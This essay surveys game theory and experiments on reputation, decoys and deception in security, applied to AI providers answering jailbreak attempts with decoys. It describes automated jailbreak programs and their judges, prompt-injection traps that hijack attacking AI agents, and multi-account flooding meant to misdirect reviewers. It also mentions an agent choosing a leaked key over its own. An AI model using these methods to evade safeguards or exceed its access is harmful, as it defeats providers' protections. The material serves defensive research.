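The chain-store argument relies on a known last round and one particular set of payoffs. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a much more general result. It depends on a limit to how often attackers can doubt a defender who always takes the same action. Manea's lecture slides, *Reputation* (2016), give a short proof of that limit.

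Suppose attackers start with a belief μ that the defender is committed, meaning that it takes a certain action every time, such as blocking a certain kind of request. Before each encounter, they expect the action with some probability p. That figure includes the chance that an uncommitted defender takes it too. If the defender then takes the action, Bayes' rule divides the belief in commitment by p, because a committed defender was certain to take it. After T encounters in which the defender always took the action, the belief is

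μ / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T).

A belief can't exceed 100%, so the product of the p's can't fall below the starting belief μ. Each encounter in which attackers gave the action a chance of 50% or less at least halves that product. If there are k such encounters, (1/2)^k must be at least μ, so k is at most ln μ / ln(1/2). For a starting belief of 1%, this limit is 6.64, so there can be at most six such encounters. Six at exactly 50% would raise the belief from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would raise it to 128%, which is impossible.

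The table shows the maximum number of doubts for other starting beliefs and for attackers who need to be more certain before they give up.

| Starting belief in commitment | Give up above 50% | Give up above 80% | Give up above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| 1% | 6 | 20 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 30 | 65 |

The doubts can come at any time, such as twice in the first week and then not again for a year, but the total stays within the limit. Stronger doubts can occur fewer times. Attackers who give the action only a 10% chance can be wrong at most twice, because each surprise multiplies their belief by ten.

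An uncommitted defender can exploit this by copying a committed one. It takes losses in a few encounters with attackers who doubt it, then gets the benefits of commitment once attackers believe it. Suppose the defender loses 10 each time an attacker doubts it and nothing when an attacker is deterred, and each encounter matters 1% less to it than the one before. With at most six doubts, its weighted average loss is at most 10 × (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 0.59. The more patient the defender, the closer it gets to the payoff from real commitment. This helps explain where the commitment in Stackelberg games could come from, since a defender that can't bind itself may still be able to convince attackers that it is committed.

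The result applies to a series of attackers who each care only about their own attempt. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* finds that the guarantee is generally weaker when the same opponent returns every time. A persistent attacker may accept a loss now to influence what the defender does later, so it may keep attacking even when it is sure of the defender's next move.

### Spending a good name

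A defender can also build a reputation for honesty and then exploit it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who relies on information from a sender who may be a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy also tells the truth at first, because only accurate information earns trust, and then lies once when enough is at stake. The receiver discovers the lie and never believes the sender again.

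Suppose a defender warns attackers about guards, and true warnings prevent 1 unit of loss a week as long as attackers believe them. If the defender values each week 5% less than the one before, future trust is worth 0.95/0.05, or 19 units. A false warning that would end this trust is worthwhile only if it immediately prevents more than 19 units of loss. The defender should therefore be honest about ordinary targets and keep its one lie for a very valuable one. Attackers can do the same calculation, so they have the most reason to doubt a warning when the target is most valuable.

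A provider could follow this pattern by openly refusing nearly all misuse and giving decoy answers only to the most dangerous requests. Attackers would have little reason to suspect any particular answer, at least until somebody exposed a decoy.

In Sobel's model, one exposed lie shows that the sender is dishonest, but a false answer from an AI model could be an ordinary mistake. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended the model in 1992 to senders who are sometimes honestly wrong. Such a sender can mislead people repeatedly, because they can't be sure that any one false statement was a lie. They do learn from the overall record, and Mailath and Samuelson report that in this model people eventually learn the sender's true character.

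### Why reputations fade

Martin Cripps, working with Mailath and Samuelson, proved in 2004 that this happens much more generally. When others see a player's conduct only imperfectly, a false reputation for commitment eventually disappears. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose attackers never stop believing that an ordinary defender might be committed.
2. They must then expect an ordinary defender to act just like a committed one, because any lasting difference would show up in the evidence.
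3. They therefore respond as they would to a committed defender, whatever the latest evidence looks like.
4. The defender eventually realizes that attackers are ignoring the evidence.
5. The committed action isn't the most profitable one at the time, so the defender stops taking it, which contradicts the second step.

The result requires noisy but informative evidence. Any single observation must be possible under the committed action, and enough observations must reveal how often the defender takes each action.

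This decline doesn't contradict Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee, which concerns a patient defender's total payoff from the start, because it may come too late to affect that total much. But Mailath and Samuelson argue that the long run still matters, partly because an observer often doesn't know how long a relationship has lasted.

The speed of the decline depends on the number of encounters. Suppose a committed defender always acts, an ordinary one acts 90% of the time, and attackers' evidence about each encounter is right two-thirds of the time. Attackers then see apparent action in 66.7% of encounters with a committed defender and 63.3% with an ordinary one. If the defender is ordinary, it takes about 940 encounters on average for attackers' odds that the defender is committed to fall by a factor of ten. A chain store might never face that many rivals, but attackers who automate their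 requests to an AI model and share the results could reach that number in a day.

Noise also makes a reputation slower to build. Mailath and Samuelson derive a version of the limit on doubts that allows for it, using relative entropy, a measure of how far a prediction is from the truth. If something happens with probability p and attackers expect it with probability q, the relative entropy is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

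The expected total over all encounters can't exceed −ln μ, which is 4.6 for a starting belief of 1%. When attackers see the action clearly, each doubt at 50% adds 0.69 to the total, so the limit allows six. When their evidence is right only two-thirds of the time, each one adds just 0.057, and the limit allows about 81 on average. The number of doubts allowed is also about 81 for a defender who deliberately acts on a random two-thirds of occasions, even if attackers see every action clearly. A provider that relies on random checks therefore has a good reason to publish the rate, because attackers would take a long time to believe it from experience alone.

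Information from other sources can undermine a reputation too. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, a signal in every round indicates whether a firm is committed to high quality, regardless of what the firm does. Customers trust the firm once they think high quality is more likely than not. Weak signals leave most of the reputation guarantee in place, but the guarantee disappears when the signals are correct more than about 78% of the time. A steady supply of accurate leaks could also eliminate a provider's reputation guarantee.

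### Decoys as evidence

Decoys deter attackers only if the attackers believe that the provider sends decoys. But a decoy has to pass for a real answer to fool the attacker who receives it, so a successful decoy provides no visible evidence of the policy meant to deter the next attacker.

Levine and Fudenberg say their result must be modified when different strategies can look the same to the other side. Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which customers choose whether to buy before a firm chooses how hard to work. If customers expect poor work, they don't buy, so they never see the good work that would change their minds. The firm can therefore earn nothing forever, even though customers think it may be committed to good work.

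Decoys create the same problem. In the earlier example, the safeguard misses 5% of attempts and the provider sends decoys in answer to about 26% of the rest. Out of 100 attempts, an attacker gets roughly 30 answers that look compliant, of which 5 are real. A provider with no decoys and a worse safeguard, which misses 30% of attempts, would also give 30 answers that look compliant, but all of them would be real. An attacker who can't test answers will never learn from experience which of the two providers they face, however many requests they send.

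This makes the attacker's initial belief decisive. With the earlier payoffs, the 26% decoy rate leaves a one-in-six chance that an answer is real, which is just low enough to deter an attacker who is certain of the policy. An attacker with any doubt about the policy thinks an answer is more likely to be real, and carries on.

Answering every blocked request with a decoy leaves the attacker more uncertain. The attacker then gets 100 compliant-looking answers, and either 95 could be fake or the provider could have no working safeguard. If β is the attacker's belief that the provider sends decoys, the chance that an answer is real is 0.05β + (1 − β). This falls to one in six only when β reaches about 88%, and few attackers are likely to be that sure without outside evidence.

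When attackers test an answer and find that it is a decoy, the provider's reputation for sending decoys grows, but that decoy has failed and may help them recognize others. Visible refusals avoid this trade-off because each one stops the attacker and shows the next attacker what to expect.

A provider could build a reputation for using decoys without exposing current ones. It could announce the policy and let an outside auditor check the share of answers that are fake, or it could publish a random sample of decoys months after using them. The audit would reveal less about what decoys look like. Honest customers would also learn from either option that some answers are fake.

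An undetected decoy does almost nothing for the provider's reputation, so reputation gives the provider little reason to send as many decoys as its policy requires. Cripps and colleagues' result suggests that attackers would eventually learn if it sent fewer. Until then, the provider would be relying on their outdated belief that it was following the policy.

### When to tell the truth, say nothing or lie

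*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) examines when a defender who meets the same attacker several times would choose truth, secrecy or deception. In each period, the defender pays for either short-term measures, such as police patrols, or lasting ones, such as barriers. New barriers are half as effective as patrols but keep half their effect in the next period. The defender then announces patrols or barriers, or says nothing. Telling the truth costs nothing extra, silence costs 1 and a false announcement costs 2, so the defender never lies just to save money on the announcement.

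In one two-period example, patrols are politically damaging for 10% of defenders, and the attacker can't tell which ones. A successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker. An attack succeeds a third of the time against patrols and half the time against new barriers, so it is worth an average of 6.7 against patrols and 10 against barriers, before subtracting its cost.

Suppose an attack costs 8, so that patrols would deter it but new barriers wouldn't. The 10% of defenders with costly patrols build barriers and falsely announce patrols, while the other 90% use patrols and say so. An attacker who hears "patrols" expects to gain 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 7, which is less than 8, and stays away. The attacker knows that some defenders lie, but the lie works because liars are rare. It would fail if they made up more than 40% of defenders.

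| Cost of an attack | Attacker | Defenders with costly patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Always attacks | Tell the truth |
| 6 | Attacks in the first period only | Lie in the second period |
| 8 | Never attacks | Lie in the first period |
| 10 | Never attacks | Tell the truth |

Deception appears only when the attacker's costs are intermediate, where the announcement can change the attacker's decision. An attacker with very low costs attacks whatever the announcement, and one with very high costs never attacks.

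In another example, secrecy can reveal a defender's strength. Ten percent of defenders have patrols twice as effective as the others'. When an attack costs 4, these strong defenders say nothing, even though silence lowers their payoff, while the weak ones announce their patrols. The attacker strikes both in the first period, but learns from the silence which defenders are strong and leaves them alone in the second. When an attack costs 6, weak defenders stay silent a third of the time, so an attacker who hears nothing can no longer be sure the defender is strong.

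In all these examples, the attacker learns at the start of each period what the defender really did in the previous one. A lie can therefore work only once, because the attacker compares it with the truth and identifies the liar. When Zhuang and colleagues removed this assumption, they found a case, with an attack cost of 9, in which the defender lies successfully in both periods. For decoy answers, a period corresponds to the time an attacker needs to discover the truth.

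Zhuang and colleagues found few cases in which secrecy or deception was stable, though they note that both are much more common in practice. They suspect this gap is partly due to their assumption that players are fully rational. They also considered only two or three periods and mostly ignored randomized strategies. Adding more periods and randomized strategies might have produced more stable cases. Their model leaves out any later loss of credibility from lying, which they suggest as a subject for future work.

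### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

In fictitious play, the learning process from the honeypot games, each side assumes that the other's past actions show how it will act in the future. An attacker can exploit a defender who learns this way by attacking a less attractive target for a while, so that the defender moves its guards to the wrong place.

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give a simple example. A defender has one guard and two targets, A and B, and loses 1 from a successful attack on either. The attacker gains 3 from A, 1 from B and nothing from a guarded target. The defender doesn't know these values and tries to learn them by varying how likely the guard is to protect each target and watching which one the attacker chooses. The attacker can act as if A were worth only 1.

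| Attacker's behavior | Guard at A | Guard at B | Attacker's average gain | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| As if A were worth 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In both cases the attacker ends up attacking A. Pretending to care less about it doubles both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss.

Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker who can imitate any set of preferences in a security game always does best by leading the defender to choose its own maximin plan, the one with the best guaranteed result. The defender could have worked out this plan without any data, so it gains nothing from learning, but it also does no worse than if it had never tried to learn.

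The same limit applies outside security games. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can lead a learning leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, by pretending it would answer any other strategy with the response worst for the leader. In the paper's example, the follower has a safe option worth 0.1, and the leader has to make the other option equally attractive. If the follower acts as if the safe option were worth 1, the leader has to give up everything, so the follower's payoff rises from 0.1 to 1 and the leader's falls from 0.9 to 0. The follower can also compute the best pretense quickly. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) extends this to games in which the players take several turns.

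These models leave out the learning phase and assume that the defender believes what it sees. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models that phase, with a defender who may know that the attacker could be lying. The defender starts with a belief about which of several types of attacker it faces and updates that belief after each attack. An attacker can give up some gain in the first round to imitate another type, then profit later when the defender puts guards in the wrong places.

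In the simulations, attackers lied most when the defender was initially unsure of their type, because a defender who is nearly certain is hard to sway. They also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had enough guards to cover most of them. In 220 random games with three rounds, five targets and two types of attacker, a defender who assumed the attacker was honest lost significantly more against a lying attacker than against an honest one. A defender who allowed for lies avoided most of that extra loss.

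Nguyen and colleagues also found an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies. It exists in a game with two targets, one guard and two types of attacker, where the defender commits in each round to the odds of guarding each target. The misled defender in the example above also had one guard and two targets, but it assumed the attacker's behavior was honest.

### Making imitation expensive

The main remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a rule for responding to what it learns, chosen to make imitation unprofitable. In the two-target example, when the attacker seems to value both targets equally, the defender could guard B 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker who really had those preferences would then choose B. An imitator must also choose B to keep up the pretense, and gains only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 from honest behavior.

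For security games with a known list of possible attacker types, Gan and colleagues found a fast way to compute the best such rule. They judged each rule by the share of the defender's payoff against an honest attacker that it preserves in the worst case. For unknown types, they suggested a simpler rule in which the defender chooses at random among equally attractive targets and steers the attacker toward the chosen one, so an imitator can't count on getting the target they want.

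In simulations with randomly chosen attacker types, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. The losses became large when the possible types included an attacker whose gains exactly matched the defender's losses, the type that other attackers most want to imitate. The danger therefore depends on whether attackers have a convenient type to imitate, and an attacker of this type is quite plausible in security.

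Outside security games, the defender's task is harder. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* that finding even a roughly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but becomes tractable if the leader can randomize and requires the rule to make honesty the follower's best choice. They also constructed games in which a leader who ignores deception loses almost its entire payoff. The attacker's calculation is easier, because Birmpas and colleagues' method finds the best lie quickly in any such game.

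All these remedies depend on the attacker having to keep imitating the same type. Gan and colleagues assume that an attacker who starts imitating another type will continue, because a sudden change would alert the defender. Someone misusing an AI model can avoid this constraint by using separate accounts. One set of accounts could send thousands of crude requests for malware to draw the provider's reviewers toward malware, while another set quietly pursued something else. The fake requests would cost very little, and the attacker would never have to act on the answers.

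A provider can respond by giving more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as misuse from long-standing paid accounts or harm that investigators have confirmed outside the model. It can also reserve a fixed share of its reviews for a random sample of all traffic, which attackers can't redirect by flooding one category. The maximin result suggests working out the best plan that uses no attack data and departing from it only when the evidence would be hard to fake.

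## Experiments with deceived attackers

Most of the attackers in the models so far reason well or make simple mathematical mistakes. Researchers have also set decoys for professional hackers and AI agents. In some of these experiments, they warned the attackers first, which directly tests whether deception still works when the attacker knows about it.

### Professional hackers and 50 decoys

*The Tularosa Study* was the largest experiment on deceiving professional attackers that its designers knew of. Its participants were red-teamers, whom organizations hire to attack their networks and find weaknesses. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed how far the red-teamers got in their attacks.

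The analysis covers 123 of the 139 participants. Each participant spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the network also contained 50 decoys, which responded to scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attack on them failed. The instructions for two groups, one with decoys and one without, included the extra line "There may be deception on the network."

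The participants had to gather as much useful information as they could. They had no fixed target, so the researchers measured progress in several ways. One measure was the use of EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing to which several of the machines were vulnerable.

| | No decoys, unwarned | No decoys, warned | Decoys, unwarned | Decoys, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
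| Successful attacks reported (average) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines (average) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| EternalBlue success messages (total) | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| EternalBlue failure messages (total) | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
| People who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Decoys slowed the attackers. The two decoy groups reported fewer successful attacks and set off fewer EternalBlue alerts on real machines, and both differences were statistically significant. They also took fewer files, though that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The exact sizes of the effects are less certain, because Ferguson-Walter and colleagues give a combined average of 1.4 reported successes for the two decoy groups, which is inconsistent with the separate averages of 2.3 and 1.9.

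The decoys seem to have worked mostly by diluting the pool of targets. When participants in these groups typed a command that named a machine, it was a decoy 52% of the time, about what chance would produce with half the machines fake. The decoys didn't need to be more tempting than real machines as long as participants couldn't tell them apart, and only one participant correctly identified any. The decoys also gave the defender early warning, because everyone who faced them set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

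The unwarned group with decoys received nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants kept retrying attacks that could never work because they blamed their tools or themselves. Equal numbers of them called the network secure and insecure.

### What the warning changed

The warning seems to have drawn attackers to the decoys. Warned participants targeted an average of 3.4 decoys with their main attack tool, compared with 1.7 for unwarned participants, and set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes instead of 21. Some apparently went looking for the deception. The one participant who correctly identified decoys was in the warned group, but also mistook several real machines for decoys and reported, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

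Only 11 of the 30 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned ones. Because the warned group set off more decoy alarms overall, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that it made less progress. But warned attackers may instead have scanned widely and then been more careful about which systems they tried to enter.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when the attacker knows about them. The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that decoys still hinder attackers who have been warned about them. The warned group with decoys set off the fewest EternalBlue alerts, but the significant difference was between it and the group with neither decoys nor a warning. The two groups with decoys used EternalBlue successfully about equally often. The researchers also tested many measures and left out most comparisons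 that showed no significant difference, so some of their significant results may be due to chance.

A warning without decoys had no significant effect on performance. People in that group reported fewer successes than people who had neither a warning nor decoys, but with about 30 people per group, the difference could be due to chance. Some of those warned blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist. A provider that only claimed to use decoys would be relying on an effect this study didn't confirm.

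The study resembles AI misuse in one important way, because a red-teamer who attacked a decoy lost only time. But the red-teamers had a single day, and the warning didn't tell them what the decoys looked like. The decoys also never simulated a successful break-in, so an attacker who got nowhere could suspect a patched machine or a faulty tool. Hidden degradation has a similar effect, since the attacker gets poor work from a model and can't tell why. A decoy answer, by contrast, looks like a success until the attacker tries to use it.

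*The Moonraker Study* (2020) came closer to testing fake successes. Its deception ran on the attacked machine, intercepting certain commands and returning prepared output. Fewer participants completed the data-theft task, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues note that those who did took longer. None of the participants knew about the deception, so the study can't show whether fake output works on people who expect it.

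### People who ignore warnings

Edward Cranford, Cleotilde Gonzalez, Sarah Cooney, Milind Tambe and colleagues tested how people respond to the warnings in the two-stage security game, some of which are false. Their participants played employees trying to steal data from monitored computers. The warnings reduced attacks, but people still attacked far more often than perfectly rational players, who would leave after every warning.

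Cranford and colleagues explained this behavior with instance-based learning, a model in which people decide by recalling similar past situations and their outcomes. Recent and frequent experiences are easiest to recall, so they influence decisions more.

Suppose an attacker gains 4 from a successful attack and loses 6 when caught, as in the earlier warning example. The attacker has ignored five warnings, losing 6 the first two times and gaining 4 the last three. The plain average is 0. But if the results are weighted from 1 for the oldest to 5 for the latest, the average is +2 and the attacker ignores the next warning. With the same results in reverse order, the weighted average is −2 and the attacker leaves.

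A defender who knows an attacker's history could therefore adjust the rate of false warnings to that person's recent experience. Cranford and colleagues designed such a scheme, and their model predicted that people would heed its warnings more often than if the rate of false warnings were fixed. A provider would struggle to copy it because attackers can hide their history by opening new accounts. Someone who can send hundreds of requests in an afternoon is also less likely to be swayed by a lucky streak.

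*An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception*, which tested disguises instead of warnings, found that participants generally preferred certainty to risk. Attackers with that preference might abandon a model known to give decoy answers, even when using it would still benefit them on average.

### AI agents that follow the bait

AI agents can now carry out many of the steps that red-teamers perform by hand. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built Mantis, a system of decoys that exploits such agents' vulnerability to prompt injection, a technique attackers normally use against other people's AI systems. When an agent breaks into a decoy, the decoy replies with text that a person looking at the screen wouldn't see. The text instructs the agent either to explore an endless set of fake folders or to run a command that gives the defender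 control of the attacker's machine.

Three agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacked three easy practice machines ten times in each configuration. The best agent succeeded about 95% of the time without Mantis. With Mantis, agents succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, and the defender achieved its own goal in about 95%. Agents in the fake folders never turned back, even when each folder listed thousands more folders, a listing that would have made a person suspicious.

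Those figures probably overstate how well the same trick would work today. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions. Pasquini and colleagues expected informed attackers to filter out the hidden text or avoid known decoys. Mantis relies on the agent obeying instructions as well as believing false information, so its success is weak evidence for decoys that only look real.

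*Perry* (2025) tested several arrangements of decoys against an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. This difference is weak evidence that decoys work, because both thefts would fall in the runs without decoys about 6% of the time even if decoys had no effect. The share of the agent's commands that went to decoys, about 90%, is better evidence.

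How well decoys work depends heavily on where they are placed. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a system called AgentTrap puts decoys beside the real weakness, where they cut attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. In Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* (2026), a small model found a real access key that the system had leaked, used it to export the protected records, and never visited any such decoy. There was only one run of each type, but the result makes sense because an attacker with a working route has no reason to explore.

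Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model.

| | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak stopped every theft, so the fake key couldn't prevent any more thefts. The fake key did identify the attacker, because using it triggered an alarm and a 15-minute block. This suggests comparing a provider's decoy answers with a better filter as well as with its current one.

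In a later test, the fake key also caught an honest agent. The agent was doing legitimate work and already had the correct key, but it chose the one that seemed to have leaked, and the system blocked it. Network defenders usually assume that honest users never touch a decoy, but that assumption becomes less safe as more honest users rely on AI agents.

### Bugs that no input can trigger

The clearest evidence on warning AI agents comes from searches for security flaws in software. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that checking a suspected flaw cost an agent about 11 times as much as suspecting it. Their system, RedHerring, adds code that appears to contain a serious flaw but runs only under a condition that no input can meet.

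One version of the condition uses square numbers. If you square any whole number and divide by 21, the remainder is never 5. Anyone can confirm this by trying the 21 possible cases. Someone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can confirm it faster, because a number that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and no square does that. RedHerring replaces 21 with the product of two very large secret primes. The defender can use the primes to prove that the condition is impossible, but an attacker who doesn't know them has no practical way to do so.

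Zhang and colleagues put five of these decoys into each of 70 test cases from 33 open-source projects, and gave agents up to three hours to find flaws. Across five models, the decoys reduced the number of real flaws found by between 38.7% and 60.4%. Agents devoted between 31% and 52% of their output to the decoys, and the models that devoted the most had the largest drops in real flaws found. The decoys were less effective when the hard condition was replaced with one that an agent could easily rule out.

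The researchers then told one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, that the code might contain decoys that no input could trigger.

| | Fewer real flaws found because of decoys |
|---|---|
| Unwarned | 60.4% |
| Warned | 37.2% |

The warning therefore helped the agent against decoys, but decoys still reduced the number of flaws it found by more than a third. The warning also lowered the number of flaws the agent found in code without decoys, presumably because the agent dismissed some real ones. Suspecting a decoy wasn't enough to make the agent abandon it. In one case without a warning, the agent suspected a red herring but kept returning to the same code and submitted five test inputs, all of which failed.

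Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say the defense doesn't depend on secrecy, because the warning revealed that decoys might exist but not how to recognize them. An attacker who learned how the decoys were built could tell an agent to skip similar code, but might then miss some real flaws. The result also depends on the fixed budget, because an attacker with more time can check more candidates. Outside volunteers who look for flaws to report would waste the same effort on decoys as attackers.

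### Agents with a list of clues

A more detailed warning can make decoys almost useless. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested three openly available models on networks that mixed honeypots and real services. All the agents got the same technical evidence from the same scans, but half also received a list of known honeypot signs and a rule for interpreting them.

| | Without clues | With clues |
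|---|---|---|
| Honeypots correctly identified | 19% | 97% |
| Real services mistaken for honeypots | 4.9% | 0.7% |

Unaided agents sometimes noticed that something was wrong, for example when a machine accepted nonsensical passwords, but they usually failed to draw the conclusion from the evidence they had. The 97% figure partly measures how well models follow a rule they have just read, and it applies to well-known honeypots whose flaws researchers had already published. The false alarms come from only one type of real service, so the clues might cause more mistakes on others.

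Cordeiro and colleagues also tried a vaguer warning. They asked each agent for its next step, then asked again after telling it that honeypots were present. Agents without the clues dropped 23% of their planned attacks and chose to avoid the target instead, and some of those targets were real. These were stated plans, not actual attacks, but the result fits the pattern in Tularosa and RedHerring. Knowing only that decoys exist makes attackers less effective against real targets too, but attackers who know what the decoys look like can avoid them.

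That difference matters for repeated misuse, because attackers who test enough decoy answers can work out the signs of a decoy. Passing this knowledge to an attacking AI agent takes almost no effort. In Cordeiro and colleagues' experiment, it was just extra text in the prompt. A provider would have to change its decoys faster than attackers could describe them.

Some signs of deception are hard for any defender to remove. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) designed an agent that screens out suspicious machines before attacking and then tests each one it enters. One test is to have the machine send data to a computer that the attacker controls. In their setup, only real machines can do this, because a responsible defender doesn't let intruders use a honeypot to attack others. Decoy answers have the same weakness because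 they have to be harmless, so an attacker who can easily check whether an answer does the harmful thing can always recognize a decoy.

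## Decoy answers to jailbreak attempts

A jailbreak is an attempt to get an AI model to give help that it should refuse. Attackers increasingly use programs to search for jailbreaks. A typical program sends a request, has a second model (the judge) score how close the answer comes to the forbidden help, and uses the score to write the next request. The judge scores far more answers than a person could test, but it relies largely on how they look. A decoy answer that looks like the forbidden help could therefore get a high score and stop the search or misdirect it.

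### Why refusals help an automated search

Models tend to refuse in standard phrases that a judge can easily recognize, so the program can discard every refusal with no effort and treat whatever remains as a likely success. It can also use refusals to work out which requests to change.

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 attacks by one such program, PAIR, on a model whose filter screened incoming requests. Twelve attacks succeeded at the first step, and the total rose to 26 by the second, 36 by the third, 80 by the fourth and 100 by the fifth. The sample seems to include only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the final figure is weak evidence of PAIR's overall success rate. If every step had the same chance of success, the first would have produced the most successes, but 44 came at the fourth, so the later requests were probably better.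 The study doesn't show whether PAIR would have improved as much without seeing the refusals.

### Real answers among fakes

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, worked out mathematically what decoys do to such a search. Their result depends on four numbers:

- *m*, the share of forbidden answers that the provider's filter misses
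- *j*, the share of real answers that the attacker's judge wrongly rejects
- *a*, the share of decoys that the judge accepts as real
- *K*, the number of accepted answers that the attacker can verify, for example by trying them out

The model assumes the worst case for the provider, in which every request the filter misses gets real help. It also assumes that the judge recognizes every refusal.

Suppose the filter misses 5% of forbidden answers, and the judge rejects 20% of real ones and accepts 80% of decoys. If the provider openly refuses whatever it catches, a try succeeds when the filter misses the forbidden answer and the judge accepts it, which happens 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of the time. The chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − 0.96^N, which is 98% for 100 tries and approaches 100% as N grows.

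If the provider sends decoys instead, 100 tries produce 5 real answers and 95 decoys. The judge accepts 4 of the real answers and 76 of the decoys, so only 4 of the 80 accepted answers, or 5%, are real. In general, the share of accepted answers that are real is

r = m(1 − j) / [m(1 − j) + a(1 − m)],

and an attacker who can verify K of them finds a real one with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − r)^K, however many requests the program sends.

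| | 1 answer verified | 10 verified | 50 verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Better judge, which accepts only 10% of decoys | 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| Better filter, which misses only 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Whether the model refuses openly or returns decoys, the attacker needs 25 tries on average to get a real answer that the judge accepts. With open refusals, that is the only answer the judge accepts. With decoys, the judge also accepts 19 fakes, so the attacker has to verify about 20 answers to find the real one. This adds about 20 minutes if verifying an answer takes a minute, and more than four months if it takes a week in a laboratory. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases where the attacker can verify every attempt directly and easily, such as an attack that aims to obtain a key.

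A better judge sharply reduces the attacker's work. If it accepts only 10% of decoys, the attacker verifies between three and four answers on average, and the chance that an accepted answer is real rises from 5% to 30%. That is above the one-in-six chance at which acting on an untested answer became worthwhile in the earlier decoy example.

The limit also applies to a single cycle of searching and verifying. An attacker who ran ten independent cycles and verified one answer in each would reach the same 40% as one who verified ten answers in one cycle. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that they don't fully model a search over several cycles, but they suggest that decoys accepted early could also mislead the attacker in later cycles, which would help the provider.

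### Tests against attack programs

Soosahabi and Namsani build each decoy from three parts. It opens with one or two sentences that seem to agree to the request. A harmless passage follows, which a small model writes from the request's words in scrambled order. The decoy ends with a detailed follow-up question, which noticeably raised a judge's scores.

They first tested the decoys on six judges, using 500 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. The judges accepted an estimated 43% to 98% of the decoys and rejected 1% to 21% of the truly harmful answers. The 98% came from Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, so a provider that used it to screen its own models' answers would get a false alarm for nearly every decoy it sent.

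They then ran three attack programs on 50 of the requests. The targets were Vicuna, an older open model with some safety training, and a version of Llama 3 modified to stop it from refusing. Llama Guard checked every answer, and the system replaced flagged answers with either a refusal or a decoy. When an attack program reported success on an unflagged answer, two other models checked the result, and the researchers settled any disagreements by hand.

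| Attack program and target (50 runs each) | Real successes with refusals | Real successes with decoys | Decoys taken for successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 10 | 0 | 44 |
| GPTFuzz, modified Llama 3 | 10 | 1 | 42 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 5 | 0 | 43 |
| PAIR, modified Llama 3 | 5 | 0 | 47 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, modified Llama 3 | 8 | 0 | 26 |

Over 300 runs, real successes fell from 41 to 1. But each run ended as soon as the judge accepted an answer. GPTFuzz could make up to 50 attempts per request, and with decoys it stopped after fewer than seven on average. An attacker who noticed that the answer was useless could restart the program with most of the attempts unused. The tests therefore measure how well decoys work against an attacker who trusts the first accepted answer, the case in which the model predicts they work best.

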